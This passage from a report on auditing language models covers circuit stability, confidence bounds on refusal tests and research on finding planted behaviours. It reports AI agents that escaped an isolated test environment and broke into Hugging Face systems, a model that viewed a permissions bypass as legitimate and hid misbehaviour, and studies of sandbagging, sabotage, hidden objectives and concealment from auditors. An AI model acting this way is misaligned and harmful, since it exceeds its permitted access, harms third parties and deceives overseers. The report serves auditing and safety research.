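A circuit describes one set of weights, so it may not hold after further training or in another model. Training Llama 2 on Shakespeare replaced most of its top bias edges, and Frank found candidate triggers for refusal in different places in different models. Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits varied within the ordinary and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B and found no systematic difference. Their comparison doesn't show whether the two versions used the same edges.

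To detect a real change, the auditor needs to know how much the circuit varies when the model stays the same. Suppose the circuits found with two samples of prompts in the old model have an index of 0.60. If the index between the old and new models' circuits is 0.55, the update has probably changed little. If it is 0.10, the update has probably changed which edges matter, provided that the new model's own circuits are about as stable as the old one's.

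This comparison works only if both versions have the same architecture. If the developer has added layers, head 17 in layer 17 may have no counterpart in the new model, and the auditor has to start again.

### A plan for repeat tests

The following plan separates the four sources of change. The auditor should keep the ranking method, the circuit size and the score the same throughout.

1. **Use several templates.** Write at least five for each behaviour, with different sentence structures, and search each one separately. Measure F and N for every circuit on every template's prompts, which takes 25 tests for five templates. Combine only templates whose circuits work on one another, and keep two further templates for the final test.
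2. **Resample the prompts.** Within each template, repeat the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits and how much the circuits' error varies. It also helps to report how often each edge appears. If the auditor stores the edge scores for each prompt, resampling requires only new averages and no further runs of the model.
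3. **Add a second task.** For gender bias, this could be an interview decision on otherwise identical applications. For refusal, it could be a harmful request in the middle of a longer conversation.
4. **Repeat the tests after each model update.** Start with the behaviour itself, including written answers, then measure F and N for the old circuit in the new model. Search again even if the behaviour hasn't changed, because a new circuit may be producing it.

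The results determine how broadly the auditor can describe the circuit.

| Result | What the auditor can claim |
|---|---|
| The edges change between samples from one template | No stable list of edges, only those that appear in nearly every sample |
| The edges are stable within templates, but the circuits fail on other templates | A separate circuit for each group of templates |
| The circuit works on all templates but fails on the second task | A circuit for the first task only |
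| F or N falls sharply after an update | A circuit for the old version only |

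## What an audit can establish about a model's safety

A circuit that passes every repeat test still explains only one behaviour. People who commission an audit usually want to know something broader, such as whether the model is safe to release. The table lists the claims an auditor might make, from the narrowest to the broadest. Each claim needs the evidence in its own row and in all the rows above it.

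| Claim | Added evidence |
|---|---|
| These parts affect this score on these prompts | An intervention on the parts, compared with interventions on random parts |
| They affect full answers | Answers written during the intervention, with labels from people who don't know which answers come from the altered model |
| The result holds for new prompts | Prompts set aside beforehand, with other templates, subjects and languages |
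| It holds for the deployed system | The same tests on the released version, with its instructions, filters and tools |
| The model is safe | Searches for failures nobody has named, limits on what the model can reach, and monitoring after release |

Few published circuit studies of refusal or bias go beyond the third claim. The fourth is harder to establish because a chat product contains more than a model. The developer adds written instructions (the system prompt), classifiers that block some requests, and tools such as a web browser. A classifier may stop a bomb-making request before it reaches the refusal circuit, and a long system prompt may change which edges carry the refusal, as a new template can.

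Ordinary use can also expose problems that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The company found "novel failures not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations", paused access and built new evaluations from those failures.

More testing of the kind that supports the fourth claim can't establish the fifth. An auditor can't test whether a model is "safe" until someone states which harms matter, what rate of them is acceptable, and who might try to cause them.

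### What 64 prompts without a failure rule out

Suppose a model refuses all 64 harmful prompts in a test. If its true failure rate is *p* and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)⁶⁴. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/64) ≈ 4.6%

A perfect result is therefore compatible with a model that answers one harmful request in 22. At that rate, a service that received 10,000 harmful requests a day would answer about 460 of them. A single failure among the 64 would raise the limit to 7.2%.

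| Prompts tested, with no failures | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Reworded copies of a prompt don't count as independent prompts. If the 64 prompts are eight requests in eight wordings each, and the wordings of a request always succeed or fail together, the auditor has only eight independent results, and the limit is 31%.

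The limit also applies only to prompts drawn in the same way. A limit from testing English requests in a public collection doesn't cover requests in Yoruba, or cases where someone keeps rewording a request until the model answers. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts worked would be 63%.

### Why a search for refusal can't rule out other behaviours

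A circuit search finds only the parts whose activations differ between the clean and corrupted prompts, so it can miss a behaviour that neither prompt triggers.

Suppose a developer has trained a model to favour one country's interests in policy discussions. An auditor who compares bomb-making requests with harmless ones never raises policy, so the parts responsible for this preference don't appear in the ranking. The model would still have the preference even if the refusal circuit's F and N were both 100%, because both figures describe only the refusal score.

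A second score for political preference would help only an auditor who already suspected such a preference. Some audits therefore start without a named behaviour and look for anything wrong.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers test open-ended audits by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, and three found the objective. Human auditors can take each test only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

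*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic replayed the auditing game with AI agents. A single agent found the planted objective 13% of the time and often failed because it fixed on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to finding the objective. This is good evidence that internal access helps an audit, but it concerns only one objective, and the researchers had developed the agent on that game.

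Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested tools on many more models. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and invented citations. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method, which produced 56 models.

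An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In every run, it could chat with the model, and it finished by making ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
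| Forcing the first words of an answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Only the last of these tools uses the model's internals. Five internal tools, including autoencoder features, raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool, internal or otherwise, beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

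Internal access clearly helped in some cases. For example, one behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation that appeared only when the user mentioned specific legislation. On one model, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With autoencoder features, the agent found it in 8 of 16, after features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But with two of the tools that didn't use internal access, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16.

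These results depend partly on the agent. On a model that cheated on programming tests, the features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger agent might have made better use of the same evidence. The success rates also overstate every tool's usefulness, because an auditor with nine wrong guesses and one right one would still have to work out which was right.

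### When concealment defeats the auditor

Auditors find an unconcealed behaviour much more easily. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work without training them to hide it. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each of these models and with two harmless ones. A researcher then classified all five correctly within two hours, without using internal evidence.

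The agent's own report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged individual incriminating conversations from the other two, but the averages hid them. A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 1,000 conversations would appear at least once in 88% of tests with 2,100 independent conversations, but in only 6% of tests with 64. The 2,100 conversations came from about 700 starting instructions, so the larger test's true advantage is probably smaller. Even when the behaviour appears, the auditor still has to read the conversation that contains it.

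An audit can fail when a model conceals its abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could identify which of five models deliberately underperformed on tests. After up to 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They missed one underperforming model and wrongly accused all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Classifiers that used the models' activations worked better than behavioural methods but also produced false alarms. Internal access helped, but not enough to make the audit reliable.

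### Comparing a new model with a panel

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, look for whatever sets a model apart from other models. They trained a dictionary of 65,536 features on the activations of four models at once, which they call the panel. To audit a fifth model, they keep the dictionary fixed and fit only a linear map D, which predicts the new model's activation *h* from the feature values *z*. The residual is the part that the map fails to predict:

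*r* = *h* − D*z*

They then train a second dictionary on the residuals. Its features should represent things the panel doesn't account for.

To test this, they planted three objectives, one of which was to promote a fictional dessert brand, in both Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. On Mistral, the best related feature ranked 12th with an ordinary autoencoder and 9th with a dictionary shared between two models. They did not run those two comparisons on Qwen. Suppressing six directions from the residual dictionary stopped the planted behaviour completely in both models.

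The ranking, however, compared answers that displayed the planted objective with matched answers that didn't. An auditor who had never heard of the dessert brand couldn't make that comparison. The experiment shows that the residual separates a known behaviour cleanly, but it doesn't show that an auditor would discover an unknown one.

The residual also contains more than the new model's peculiarities. The map left 59% of the variation in Mistral's activations unexplained, but the dictionaries left 31% to 53% unexplained even in the panel's own models. Anything common to the whole panel also counts as normal, so if all four models associate nurses with "she", the same stereotype in a fifth model wouldn't stand out.

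Wu and Che also examined Qwen without planting anything in it. They compared political answers with others and found residual features for emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and public order. When they suppressed these features, Qwen refused 64% of a set of political prompts, down from 100%, and 100 answers about topics such as mathematics and recipes hardly changed. This is useful evidence about political refusal, although they had chosen to study politics beforehand. They limit the finding to their prompts and to a panel of Western-trained models.

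### An agent that went beyond its task

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit software vulnerabilities. The models ran as agents, taking many actions in a row, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got around the isolation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test.

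A refusal test measures whether a model declines requests that it should decline. OpenAI wanted the models to attempt these tasks, so refusing would have been wrong. The problem was how the agents pursued the tasks, and an auditor who had located a refusal circuit using harmful requests would have had no warning of it.

The conditions also differed from those of a refusal test. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. An auditor could test for this failure by giving an agent an impossible task and recording whether it stays within its limits, but would have to think of the failure first.

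OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the evaluation. In a later test, adding the system prompt and surrounding software from its products reduced the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI made this measurement itself, and it covers one kind of failure, but it illustrates why a claim about a deployed system needs separate tests. Results for the product don't apply to the same model running inside the company without those safeguards.

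### Internal evidence in system cards

A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for its system cards, Anthropic frequently uses tools that read a model's activations. Recent cards included claims that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy" and that it knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehaviour. Both claims concern alignment rather than refusal or social bias.

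The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, tested how much interpretability tools help in predicting a model's behaviour. An automated system found unexpected behaviours, edited the prompts that produced them and sampled 30 responses to each version. Other agents then predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some saw only the transcript, while others could also use autoencoder features or one of two tools that describe activations in words. None of the tools improved the predictions.

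The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but these were already visible in the transcript. Their output almost never described the part of the prompt as the cause of the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues caution that system cards deal with more sophisticated behaviours, which the tools may represent better. Karvonen and colleagues still recommend treating causal claims based on the tools' output as only suggestive, and testing them where possible by changing the prompt or the activations.

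A circuit audit changes a model's activations, so it can provide stronger evidence of cause than only reading them can. Suppose a system card claims that a model refused a request because it recognised the request as harmful. An auditor could patch the activations linked to harm and check whether the model still refuses, using random patches as a control.

### What outsiders and the law can check

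People without access to a model's weights can measure refusal rates for different groups, try new wordings and languages, and check for over-refusal. They can also test some explanations. If a developer claims that a refusal depends on the word "bomb", replacing the word should change the answer.

People who can only use a model through a chat window can't confirm which parts of it produce an answer, or whether a published circuit still exists in the version they are using. They can repeat the experiment on an open model, but that tests the method and not the product. Even some of AuditBench's behavioural tools require more than chat access, because they force the start of an answer or remove the chat formatting.

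An auditor can satisfy bias-audit law using only a tool's outputs, without knowing how the tool produced them. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated tools used in hiring. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If the tool selects 40% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8.

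Laws on the most capable models don't require a circuit audit either. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. It also lets the European Commission request access to a model, including its source code, for its own evaluations. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, but neither law specifies evidence from activations.

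### When to look inside

A circuit audit is most useful when two models refuse equally often for different reasons. One model may refuse dangerous biology questions because it detects a hazard, while another refuses them because it responds to technical vocabulary. *BioRefusalAudit* tried to measure this distinction. The second model could answer a dangerous question written in plain words. If ablating the parts that respond to vocabulary stopped its refusals, the auditor would know that the refusals were fragile before finding a plainly worded question that the model answers.

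Internal evidence can also show what needs repair. Ifebi and colleagues found signs that models detected harm in some languages without refusing. Refusal rates alone can't distinguish this failure from a failure to detect the harm at all. A developer would need to strengthen the link between detection and refusal in the first case, and teach the model to recognise the harm in the second.

Behavioural tests can often find the same weakness with less work, by trying more prompts. By changing the formatting, Zhao and colleagues showed that Llama 3's refusals are fragile. A behavioural test can also cover the whole product, including its filters and system prompt.

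Two AuditBench behaviours resemble refusal and group bias, and behavioural methods worked best on both. One set of models withheld information from users who might harm animals, and chat alone revealed this in 60 of 64 runs. Another set gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Chat rarely revealed this and none of the internal tools helped, but generating the user's messages exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

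Behavioural tests are clearly better for estimating how often a system fails. A circuit audit is worth the effort when the auditor needs to know why a model refuses, or which untested prompts are most likely to get past the refusal. The auditor then has to check the audit's predictions with behavioural tests.

### Wording a finding

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's two-stage circuit has some of the strongest evidence of any refusal circuit. It would still be wrong to report it as "the safety mechanism of Qwen". An auditor could word the finding as follows:

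In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit of 10,699 edges recovered 85.61% of the fall in first-token refusal log-odds caused by removing the refusal direction at every layer. When giving full answers to 64 harmful requests, the model refused 63 unaltered, 58 with only the circuit intact (95% interval 81% to 96%), and 2 with only the circuit corrupted (1% to 11%). It refused 20 with the whole network corrupted, and it is unknown why this number is higher than 2. On these requests and with this corruption, the circuit was enough to produce most refusals, and most refusals stopped without it. These results do not establish that the model normally forms its refusals through these edges, and they do not cover other kinds of refusal, other languages or any deployed product. Given one failure in 64, the unaltered model's true failure rate could be as high as 7.2% on requests drawn in the same way.
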